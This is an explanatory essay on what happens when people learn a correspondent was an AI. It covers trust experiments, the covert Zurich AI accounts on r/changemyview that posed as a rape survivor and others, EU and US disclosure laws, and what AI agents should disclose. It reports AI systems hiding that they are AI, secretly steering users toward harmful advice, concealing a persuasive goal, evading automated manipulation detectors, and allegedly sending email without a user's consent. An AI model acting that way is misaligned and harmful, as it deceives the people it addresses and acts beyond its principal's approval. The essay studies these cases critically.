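Recipients rarely suspect AI unless someone mentions it, so a chatbot can help a dater make a good first impression. To measure the effect of mentioning it, *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into one score, where 0 is the average for all participants.

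| What people learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or an AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Mentioning that an AI might have written the email lowered the score by 0.30 compared with saying nothing, a little over a fifth of the 1.37 drop when it was certain that an AI had written it.

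The averages also give a rough idea of how likely people thought it was that an AI had written the email. If their impression under uncertainty is a weighted average of the two certain cases, and p is the probability they gave to the AI, then

0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94), so p ≈ 0.2

Zhu and Molnar consider a guess of one in five too trusting, because 46% of their participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But the relevant figure is the share of messages, not of people. On average, participants had used AI this way on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, and they presumably wrote other messages on those days without it. A guess of one in five may therefore be too suspicious for a typical email, though perhaps too trusting for a cover letter.

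The later version of this work, published in 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior*, reports two experiments with more than 1,300 participants. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who often used AI themselves were no more suspicious than people who never did.

These results are compatible with the harm to innocent partners. Hohenstein and colleagues asked participants directly about smart replies, and readers of the Airbnb profiles had a reason to think about AI. Suspicion seems to hurt innocent people mainly once something has brought AI to mind, as discovering the truth about Tom certainly would for Ruth. If the discovery works like the warning that an AI might have written Alex's email, Ruth will think a little less of other strangers who write to her, but not nearly as badly as if she knew they were using AI. None of the experiments described here tests this by having people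 discover one hidden AI and then judge a different, innocent correspondent.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Revealing that a counterpart was an AI can make a whole community think about AI at once. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025), and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI.

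Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the accounts' comments. For each post, the Zurich researchers had language models write 16 possible replies and another model choose the best, which they posted after a random delay. For some replies, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The instructions to that model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

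In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. It posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

On 17 March, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the forum's moderators about it. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling anyone else. Members learned about the experiment on 26 April, 40 days after the moderators, from a long post titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). To the members, the researchers had been exposed, which people seem to punish more than admission.

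The post said the moderators had asked the university to advise against publishing the results, review how it had approved the study and apologise publicly. They also wanted closer supervision of such experiments and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission first, but they didn't ask for money.

The university's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and formally warned the lead researcher. It promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It said it had no power to prevent publication, and that blocking it would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the commission had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's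 rules, but this advice wasn't binding.

Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts. It told Research Live that it had identified most of them before the experiment was revealed and had since improved its detection tools. The researchers later apologised to the forum's members, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

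### What the forum lost

Nobody seems to have measured how much trust the forum lost. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell University lab on online communities. She asked whether people would still trust that they weren't engaging with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader commented that they would stop letting anyone online change their mind if bot accounts became common. Another thought the experiment had only broken misplaced trust.

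People who comment on a scandal are a poor guide to what the forum's 3.8 million users think. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the number of posts, deltas and accusations of being a bot on the forum before and after 26 April, and checking whether similar forums changed in the same way.

Any member who gave a delta to one of the AI accounts also has to decide whether to change her mind back. If an argument relied on a law or a published study, she can check the source, and the argument is as good as before. But a story about surviving abuse isn't evidence of anything if nobody lived through it. Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to outside sources in 75% of the comments and appeals to personal experience in 65%, so at least 39% used both. In those cases, she would have to work out which part had persuaded her.

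The moderators helped members do this by leaving the comments up and naming the 13 accounts that were still active. The list probably also protected innocent users. If the moderators had said only that some accounts were AIs, members would have had reason to doubt anyone who had argued with them. The protection was incomplete because the list left out accounts that Reddit had already removed. A company that has hidden an AI could go further and tell each customer which messages the AI wrote.

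### Apology, explanation and compensation

None of the experiments described here compares ways of repairing trust after someone has hidden that a counterpart was an AI. The best available evidence comes from research on other kinds of deception, so it may not apply fully.

In a laboratory experiment by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow (2006), people played a repeated game for money with a partner who at first behaved untrustworthily. When the partner then behaved well consistently, trust recovered. But if the partner had also deceived them, trust did not fully recover during the experiment, even after an apology, a promise to change and a run of good behaviour. A promise sped up the recovery, though less so after deception. The experiment was short, so it doesn't show whether trust would fully recover over a longer period.

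This is also harder to apply to a hidden AI because people in the game could see in every round whether their partner had behaved well. If the company behind Tom promised Ruth that a human would write to her from now on, she couldn't tell from the next message whether it had kept its promise. She would need some other way to check, such as meeting the person. If Tom were a real person who had used a chatbot, he could easily offer to meet her.

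Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues (2004) found that people repaired trust better by apologising when an accusation concerned their competence, and by denying it when it concerned their integrity. One explanation is that most of us take a single lie as a sign of someone's character but judge a single mistake less severely, and an apology for lying confirms the lie. However, when evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had apologised were trusted more than people who had denied the accusation.

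When someone exposes a company's undisclosed AI, there is usually evidence, so denial would be foolish. The company may be tempted to call the secrecy an oversight, which shifts the question from its honesty to its competence. That explanation is worth giving if it's true, but otherwise it is a second lie that people could discover.

The Zurich researchers apologised twice. The first time, they defended the experiment and still meant to publish. The moderators told members that nobody had substantively addressed their concerns. The second time, the researchers gave something up by promising not to publish or use the data. But Reddit was by then threatening legal action, so it is hard to tell how much of the apology was remorse. They also worded it cautiously, regretting discomfort that the study "may have caused". There is no survey of what members thought of either apology.

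People who apologise should probably write the apology themselves. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when the writer had used AI. The effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar. In a similar experiment by Lim and colleagues, people were less willing to forgive a company for a data breach when ChatGPT had helped with its apology. Neither experiment involved an apology for hiding an AI, but people would presumably react even worse if AI were used to write one.

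An explanation should help most when it shows something good about the sender. Nakano and colleagues found that disclosure did less damage when readers could still see human effort. If a real Tom had drafted his messages with a chatbot, he could show Ruth the parts he wrote himself and tell her why he wanted help. The company that invented Tom has nothing comparable to show her. Its explanation could even widen the damage. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who learned about an AI adviser's hidden motive finished the study with less trust in AI generally.

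Compensation is also untested. A refund makes up for lost money, so it might satisfy customers underpaid by an insurer's hidden AI. But it gives them little reason to expect honesty next time, and a generous payment might look like an attempt to buy their silence. Ruth lost evenings rather than money, and she may want what the r/changemyview moderators mostly asked for, which was changes that would make a repeat less likely.

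### After the day of the reveal

Nearly all the studies discussed so far stopped collecting responses within minutes of the reveal, and many stopped before it. The German students who had grown close to a chat partner learned that it was an AI from an email weeks later, and nobody asked how they felt about it.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views (2023)* describes another experiment with a late explanation, in which a writing assistant shifted people's opinions about social media. The researchers later paid participants $0.50 to read an explanation of the findings. The 1,469 people who completed it took a median of 109 seconds, and 839 left comments. The researchers could easily have added a few questions to measure how far people trusted such assistants, or the researchers themselves, after a real delay. Nakano and colleagues also call for studies that follow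 people over time.

It is hard to predict what such studies would find. Part of the damage might fade, since anger usually does. It might also fade through what persuasion researchers call the sleeper effect, in which people at first discount a message from a source they distrust but later remember the message better than the source. Ruth may keep using the tip about tomato plants long after she has stopped thinking about where she got it. Her distrust of the company could last longer, because she remembers the company for deceiving her.

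Her distrust of other people could also persist because, if she stops answering strangers in the gardening group, she won't find out that most of them are real. Writing back, and eventually meeting one of them to swap seedlings, would give her better evidence than any apology could.

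## What do laws and AI developers' rules require?

The European Union and several American states now require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. With such a notice on the first evening, Ruth would have known from the start that Tom was an AI, instead of finding out on the eighth day. These laws mostly bind businesses, and they cover the start of an exchange in much more detail than the rights of someone who finds out late.

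### The European duty to tell people at the start

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, available in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". A provider is the firm or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The information must be clear and reach each person no later than their first interaction with the system.

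Providers don't have to disclose that people are dealing with an AI when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public doesn't. The Commission also notes that people who know chatbots exist may not recognise one when they meet it. An AI that unexpectedly contacts someone, asks about their operation and writes a poem about their garden would not be obvious enough to qualify.

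According to the guidelines, a provider can't rely on its terms and conditions, or on the label "assistant", to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. One prominent notice before the exchange is usually enough, but AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat it. Any system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks what it is or seems confused about that.

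The guidelines apply the same duty to AI agents that negotiate, buy things or handle someone's letters. Wherever an agent is reasonably likely to deal with a person, it should disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. If Tom's agent haggles with Ruth over the lawnmower, it should tell her that it is an AI working for Tom. The duty to name Tom has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50 itself mentions only the AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

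If Tom has a chatbot draft his messages but checks and sends them himself, this rule doesn't require anyone to tell Ruth about the chatbot, because she is dealing with him and not directly with the AI. A company can't claim this exception just because its staff could have stepped in. Someone must have properly reviewed the messages and sent them.

Article 50 puts the duty to inform people on the agent's provider, not on Tom. The Act's separate obligations for people who use AI don't cover purely personal, non-professional activity, which presumably includes selling one old lawnmower. So Tom doesn't breach Article 50 if he tells his agent to pose as him, but the company that built the agent may have breached it by building one that would obey him.

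The AI Act also allows police to use undercover AI if a law authorises it, and it excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The European Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A repeat of the r/changemyview experiment might therefore fall outside Article 50. Ethics boards and the forum's own rules would then be the main protection for its members.

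### Marks, labels and fines

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. The mark needn't be visible, so it wouldn't warn Ruth as she read, but it could help her find out later if she ran Tom's poem through a detector and the mark had survived copying. The rule could therefore lead to more late discoveries, at least until companies get used to giving the notice at the start.

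Anyone who uses the AI professionally must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The duty to tell people about the AI still applied from 2 August. Of the duties in Article 50, the amendment delayed only marking, and only for systems already on the market by 2 August, whose providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. All of Article 50's duties now apply. Nobody has to label material published before August.

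Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

### What American states require

Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), so the American duties come mainly from states. California's bot law, in force since 2019, is the oldest of those described here and one of the narrowest. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot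 is not liable.

California's bot law applies only when someone uses a bot to deceive a person about both the bot's identity and the content of its messages. Suppose Tom has his agent pose as a human so that Ruth will believe a false story about his daughter needing a bicycle for school. That could break the law, if a court counts a private bicycle sale as a commercial transaction. If the agent lets Ruth assume she is texting a human but tells no other lie, it probably doesn't break the law. The law sets no fine of its own, so prosecutors would generally have to use California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have widened the bot law, but it stalled in committee.

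California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must clearly say that it isn't, regardless of anyone's intentions. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that the chatbot isn't human, and remind them at least every three hours.

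For adults, the law doesn't say when the notice is due. A notice would make little sense after a week of deception, but a fixed deadline would have been clearer. The law also may not cover Tom. He behaved like a companion, but the law applies to operators of platforms where users engage with companion chatbots, and Ruth met him in a gardening group.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. Another New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor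 signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless they give clear notice. Violations fall under the state's unfair trade practices law, with penalties of up to $10,000 for an intentional breach.

Under Utah's law, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose it if someone clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in high-risk exchanges, such as those that use health or financial data to give personal advice. A separate Utah law requires mental health chatbots to tell users they are AI before use. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation.

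*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve states that require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Only the laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force when it was written, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law is the strictest on lying. It requires providers to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, adult or child.

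Large companies in California will also have to disclose their customer service chatbots from January 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A customer who learns she is talking to a chatbot can ask for a human, and the company must then try to connect her within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment within one business day, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California legislation end of session check in*.

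### Who has to tell Ruth, and when?

The table covers the main disclosure duties in force in December 2026. A dash means the law has no separate rule about answering when someone asks.

| Law | At the start | When asked | A private person's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, under the guidelines | Duty on the agent's provider, not the user |
| California bot law | Only to avoid liability for a deceptive sale or vote | – | Can apply to the user, but needs intent to deceive |
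| California companion law | Notice if users would be misled, with no time stated for adults | – | Says nothing |
| New York companion law | Yes, then every three hours | – | Says nothing |
| Maine | Notice if consumers could be misled, with no time stated | – | Says nothing |
| Utah | Only for some professionals and mental health chatbots | Yes, for businesses | Says nothing |

The American laws were written mainly for companies with many customers. Most don't cover a private person who uses an agent to sell a lawnmower or keep up a friendship. That gap matters more as agents get cheaper, because one person can now use them to have the same conversation with a hundred strangers.

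### Rights after a late discovery

None of the laws in the table gives people a specific right to be told afterwards that a counterpart was an AI. In some places, a company that didn't tell Ruth at the start has broken the rule, but the rule doesn't require it to tell her later. In Europe, she could use data protection law to ask what the company holds about her and request that it delete her messages. Asking might reveal that she had been talking to an AI, but she would have to be suspicious enough to ask.

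The disclosure laws don't give her a right to cancel an agreement either, though contract law sometimes does. Under European consumer law, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. If a business misled them unfairly, they may also be able to get compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. The European Commission says the use of AI may be an essential feature of a paid service, such as a companion app, in which case the seller must disclose it before the customer is bound. These consumer rules don't help much against a private seller like Tom.

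California's companion law comes closest to compensating people for discovering that they were talking to an AI. A person who "suffers injury in fact" from a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law doesn't say that the injury must be financial, so a court would have to decide whether a week of wasted evenings or the distress of losing a friend who never existed is enough. In Maine, a consumer can sue under the unfair trade practices law if she has lost money or property, which Ruth hasn't. Fines in Europe, New York and Utah may deter companies, but Ruth wouldn't receive the money.

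### What AI developers allow

Developers publish rules for their models and for the people who use them. Some are stricter than the law, and the rules change often. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, lets a business give Claude a different name and personality. But under the January 2026 version, Claude should "never deny being an AI if it is asked directly and sincerely". Because this covers only sincere questions, Claude can still play a human character in a story when a user has asked it to.

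This rule gives less protection to someone who never thinks to ask. The constitution also tells Claude not to deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for, so a Claude agent negotiating for Tom shouldn't claim to be human. It is less clear whether the agent must volunteer that it is an AI, or what it should do if Tom wants every text signed with his name. Helping Tom write a letter that he signs is ordinary drafting, but signing his name to texts in a conversation he never sees misleads the recipient.

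OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, stated in 2025 that by default the assistant "should not mislead the user". If Tom's AI agent texts Ruth, the user is Tom, so that sentence alone doesn't protect Ruth.

AI developers' rules for their customers cover more of these cases. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms of use, people could not "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not". Anthropic's 2025 usage policy barred people from using Claude to convince someone that they were talking to a human, and required businesses to disclose when their customers were dealing with a chatbot. Google's December 2024 policy prohibited claims that a human alone had created AI-generated content, if the aim was to deceive.

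These terms bind private users as well as companies, so Tom could break them by telling Ruth that he wrote his chatbot's messages himself. But the terms are a contract between Tom and the developer, so Ruth generally can't enforce them. If the developer finds out, it can do little more than close his account.

Models don't always follow their developers' rules. A 2025 study found that models of that time would keep up a human persona when instructed to, but it is too old to show what current models do. A good new test would wait until late in a long, friendly exchange to ask the model whether it is an AI, when it has played a persona for days and an honest answer would hurt the business behind it. That is a much harder test than asking in the first message.

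### Should the law require labels at all?

The main objection to mandatory labels is that they can leave people worse off. In the experiments described earlier, people cooperated less with a declared AI, took out fewer loans from one and learned slightly less from labelled health posts. If an AI is otherwise honest, a law that requires it to identify itself may put people off using it even when it would have helped them.

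The usual reply is that people are entitled to know. The European Commission says the duty is meant to help people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust what they hear. On this view, a company shouldn't decide that Ruth would be better off with a false belief, even if she would have made a poor choice knowing the truth. She may also care about something the experiments didn't measure, such as whether a person is listening.

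This reply needs some support, because people aren't entitled to every fact that would change their behaviour. If customers bought less from sellers of a certain religion, hardly anyone would want a law requiring sellers to disclose their religion. A critic could say that distrust of a helpful AI is the same kind of prejudice, and that labels encourage it.

The comparison works only where nothing important depends on the counterpart being human. A truck driver offered a load mainly needs to know the route and the pay. Someone confiding in a friend needs to know whether the friend can care about her, remember her out of affection or visit her in the hospital. Whether the friend is an AI is relevant to all of these, so she has a reason beyond prejudice to prefer a human. The case for a mandatory notice is much stronger for companions than for freight calls. Bargaining falls in between, since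 Ruth may be giving a discount out of kindness.

Customers can also have practical reasons to want to know they are talking to an AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee defended the customer service law partly by arguing that chatbots save companies money but waste customers' time on problems that a person could solve in five minutes. A customer who knows she is talking to a chatbot can ask for a person instead of repeatedly explaining her problem.

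Lawmakers can also avoid some of the downsides of labels by choosing where to require them. Under Article 50, the CDC's health posts wouldn't need a visible label if staff had reviewed them and the agency took editorial responsibility. That exemption makes sense for advice about strep throat, but trust in the agency could still fall if people found out that AI wrote the posts, as it did in the CDC experiment.

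The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing AI labels because they see them everywhere. A more serious risk is that people will treat a missing label as a sign that they are talking to a human. A company that ignores the law could then deceive them more easily, and someone in Ruth's position would have had more reason to believe that Tom was human.

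## What should an AI agent acting for someone disclose, and when?

Disclosure laws mostly concern one fact, that the counterpart is an AI, but an agent could disclose much more. Suppose Tom has a software agent sell his lawnmower to Ruth. Its first text to her could read: "I'm an AI agent selling a lawnmower for Tom Reed. He wants the highest price I can get. I can accept an offer without asking him. He'll see the price we agree on but won't read our messages."

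That text contains five facts: that the agent is an AI, whom it acts for, what it is trying to get, what it may agree to without approval, and whether a human reads the exchange. Ruth needs Tom's name to know whom to complain to if the mower breaks. She can use his aim to judge the agent's assurance that the mower can handle a slope. She can tell whether the agent's "yes" settles the matter if she knows its authority. If no human reads the messages, she needn't mention her bad back in the hope of a lower price.

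Researchers have often tested the effect of telling people about the AI, and occasionally of telling them about its aim, but they have hardly tested the other three disclosures.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that a label on a policy text made little difference to how persuasive it was. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026, tested labels in live conversations and also tested disclosing the chatbot's aim. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The AI had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that this was its goal.

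One group saw no label. A second group saw a card and a banner labelling the chatbot as an AI. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including an instruction to hide its goal.

| Outcome | No label | AI label | AI label and aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| "I feel deceived", from 1 to 7 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |

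The AI label changed neither persuasion nor felt deception, but stating the aim halved persuasion and slightly raised felt deception (d of about 0.2). The label added little because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a label would have done for Ruth, who thought Tom was a man.

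The best-informed group felt the most deceived. The chatbot hid its goal from everyone during the chat, but only this group knew about it. A low score for felt deception can therefore mean that the deception worked. The card may also have raised the informed group's score by revealing that the chatbot had been ordered to conceal its goal, and a chatbot without that order might not have made anyone feel deceived. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the aim, the method and the order to conceal together, not separately.

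People who knew the aim also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on 7-point scales. The AI label had no such effect. If people can easily recognise a campaign's chatbot as AI, the campaign therefore has little reason to hide that fact but a strong reason to hide the chatbot's instructions.

Participants who were told the aim didn't end their conversations early. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group and were about twice as likely to disagree openly (15.5% against 7.1%). But they were paid and had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas a stranger who gets an unwanted message from a campaign can ignore it.

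### Learning about a hidden incentive during the chat or after it

In an October 2026 study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Kynnedy Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The AI secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After its third reply, about half of the participants began to see warnings that named the pressure tactics in its messages and the incentive behind them. The rest learned about the incentive only in the debrief at the end.

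By the end of the chat, people without warnings had moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the AI was pushing, compared with 3.3 points for people with warnings. Trust in the AI's good intentions averaged 5.02 out of 7 without warnings and 3.51 with them. Smith and colleagues didn't ask about its intentions again after the debrief, so the study can't show how far trust in that AI fell among people who learned late. They asked again about its advice, and they measured trust in AI assistants generally at the start of the study and after the debrief.

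| Rating, from 1 to 7 | No warnings: before → after | Warnings: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The advice was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| The advice was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |
| AI assistants are honest about their aims | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| AI assistants have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |

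The debrief lowered people's opinion of the advice. But even after learning that the AI had been working against them, people who had seen no warnings were more willing to act on its advice (3.63) than warned people had been before the debrief (3.23). The warnings pointed to particular phrases in the messages, which may have been more convincing than a general explanation afterwards. People may also have been reluctant to contradict ratings they had given a few minutes earlier. Nobody rated their beliefs again after the debrief, so it isn't known how much of the 15-point shift remained.

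In the CDC experiment, late disclosure damaged trust in the sender more than early disclosure did. This study suggests that late disclosure also reduces the sender's influence less, which makes it a poor choice for both the sender and the recipient.

General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, by around half a point for honesty. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall to the manipulative conversation, but they didn't measure general trust between the chat and the debrief, so the debrief could have caused it. They also had no group that talked to an honest AI. Only the warned group lost much confidence that AI assistants have users' interests in mind. Watching a tool flag one AI's tricks in real time may make people more suspicious of AIs that don't use any.

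The warnings worked because the researchers could see the AI's private plan for each reply. When they had another AI look for the tactics in the conversation alone, it hardly agreed with human judges. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with 1,035 people, found a similar problem. It tested nine automated scores for manipulation or persuasion, and only one was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.14).

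Ruth therefore can't reliably work out an agent's aim from its messages, and neither can software that reads them for her. Someone who knows the agent's instructions has to tell her. That person could lie, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

### Choosing an expert whose AI has visible instructions

A car owner often can't tell whether she needed the repair a mechanic sold her, even after paying for it. Economists call such services credence goods. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) built a small market of this kind and, in one part, varied whether customers could see the instructions given to an expert's AI. Customers who could see them did so before choosing an expert, so the experiment tests upfront disclosure, not a late reveal.

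Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and earned 10 points, minus the price, if an expert solved it. The cheap treatment solved only small problems. Four experts posted prices, and the customer could hire one or take 1.6 points instead. Experts could set prices and choose treatments themselves or delegate both to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and customers could always see which experts had delegated.

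In some versions, the AI always tried to maximise the expert's earnings. In others, experts chose its aim, for example to earn as much as possible for themselves, to maximise the two sides' combined earnings or to treat both sides fairly. The 610 customers either saw the aim or didn't. These are the results when no rule stopped experts from cheating:

| Version | Customers who hired an expert | Average customer earnings | Average expert earnings |
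|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chose the aim, customers saw it | 80% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Expert chose the aim, customers didn't see it | 66% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| AI always selfish, customers knew | 56% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| AI always selfish, customers didn't know | 70% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Customers who didn't know that the AI was selfish earned less than the 1.6 they could have had by walking away. When told, some walked away and others went to human experts, which helped the customers but reduced the experts' earnings. When experts could choose the AI's aim, disclosure helped those who had chosen a generous one. The share of customers picking a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share picking one that maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%.

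The published test results for the 80–66 and 56–70 comparisons are identical, which looks like a copying error. But with about 150 customers in each version, a gap of 14 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance in either case.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to Tom's agent. The researcher guaranteed that the stated aims were true, whereas Ruth would have only the agent's word. The experts also didn't know, when choosing an aim, that customers might see it. An expert who knew might choose a generous-sounding aim and make up for it by charging more.

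Whether the expert was a human or an AI mattered less when customers had protection. In a separate comparison without any rules, 66% of customers hired an expert when all the experts were human, against 44% to 50% when all were AIs. When experts had to solve the problem they were paid for, 77% to 78% of customers hired one, whether the experts were humans or AIs. If Ruth could return a faulty mower for a full refund, she would have less reason to care whether a person or an AI had told her that it worked.

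### Agents that write to strangers

By late summer 2026, AI agents were sending people unsolicited emails, and many said at once that they were AIs. On 8 September, for example, Jonas Kgomo got an email about a publishing tool called Caveat. The sender signed itself Christopher, said it was an AI agent on a platform called iLands, criticised the way Caveat was presented and offered to write a short memo on the subject.

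The AI label didn't answer the most practical questions. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo asks whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had decided to contact him on somebody's behalf, and who would take responsibility if he replied. He also describes two agents that wrote to the founder of a company called DB Pro and disclosed that they were AIs. Another email, to the philosopher Toby Ord, came from a self-described AI journalist called Sam Ellis. Ellis said that a human operator reviewed publication decisions, a rare example of an agent disclosing what it can't do alone.

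In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes an email in which an AI agent made an unusually full disclosure. In its opening paragraph, the agent said it was an autonomous copy of Claude with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn it into $10. It also listed its rules there, including never claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked, but it didn't name its operator.

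Even a well-labelled message takes up the reader's time. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*, reports that thousands of iLands agents had begun looking for clients and were flooding strangers with offers. People can easily ignore one polite email from an agent that accepts no for an answer, but a hundred a day would bury the messages they want.

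These cases probably make agents look more honest than they are, because people who don't notice an AI have nothing to report. Other senders hide who is writing. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, describes how Movchan Agency pitched stories to journalists in the names of invented publicists, some of whom had AI-generated faces. A journalist who discovers this doesn't know which real person, if any, she has been dealing with, and Ruth had the same problem with the company behind Tom.

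Agents may also act without their principal's approval. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from the user's Gmail account. The claim is unconfirmed, but it shows why a recipient might want to know what an agent is allowed to do without approval, because an email from a person's own address looks as if that person meant to send it.

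*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that when an agent is human, the principal is responsible for controlling how much authority the agent appears to have, so the other side can usually rely on appearances. Human agents also implicitly promise that they have the authority they claim, and someone who loses money because they didn't can sue them. Ruth can't usefully sue software, so if Tom's AI agent accepts $90 and he then says it had no right to, her claim has to be against him, and she needs his name to bring it.

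### Proposals for identifying agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests registering agents and giving each one a credential that other computers can check. The credential would trace the agent to a legally responsible person and state what that person has authorised. A bank could check the credential when an agent contacted it, without consulting a central database, and turn unregistered agents away. The customer would get a reliable record of what the agent had done in her name. As more organisations refused unregistered agents, the incentive to register would grow.

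This should work better for opening an account than for haggling. If the credential stated that Tom's agent could accept as little as $70, Ruth would offer $70. The agent would need a way to prove that a particular deal was within its authority without revealing the limit.

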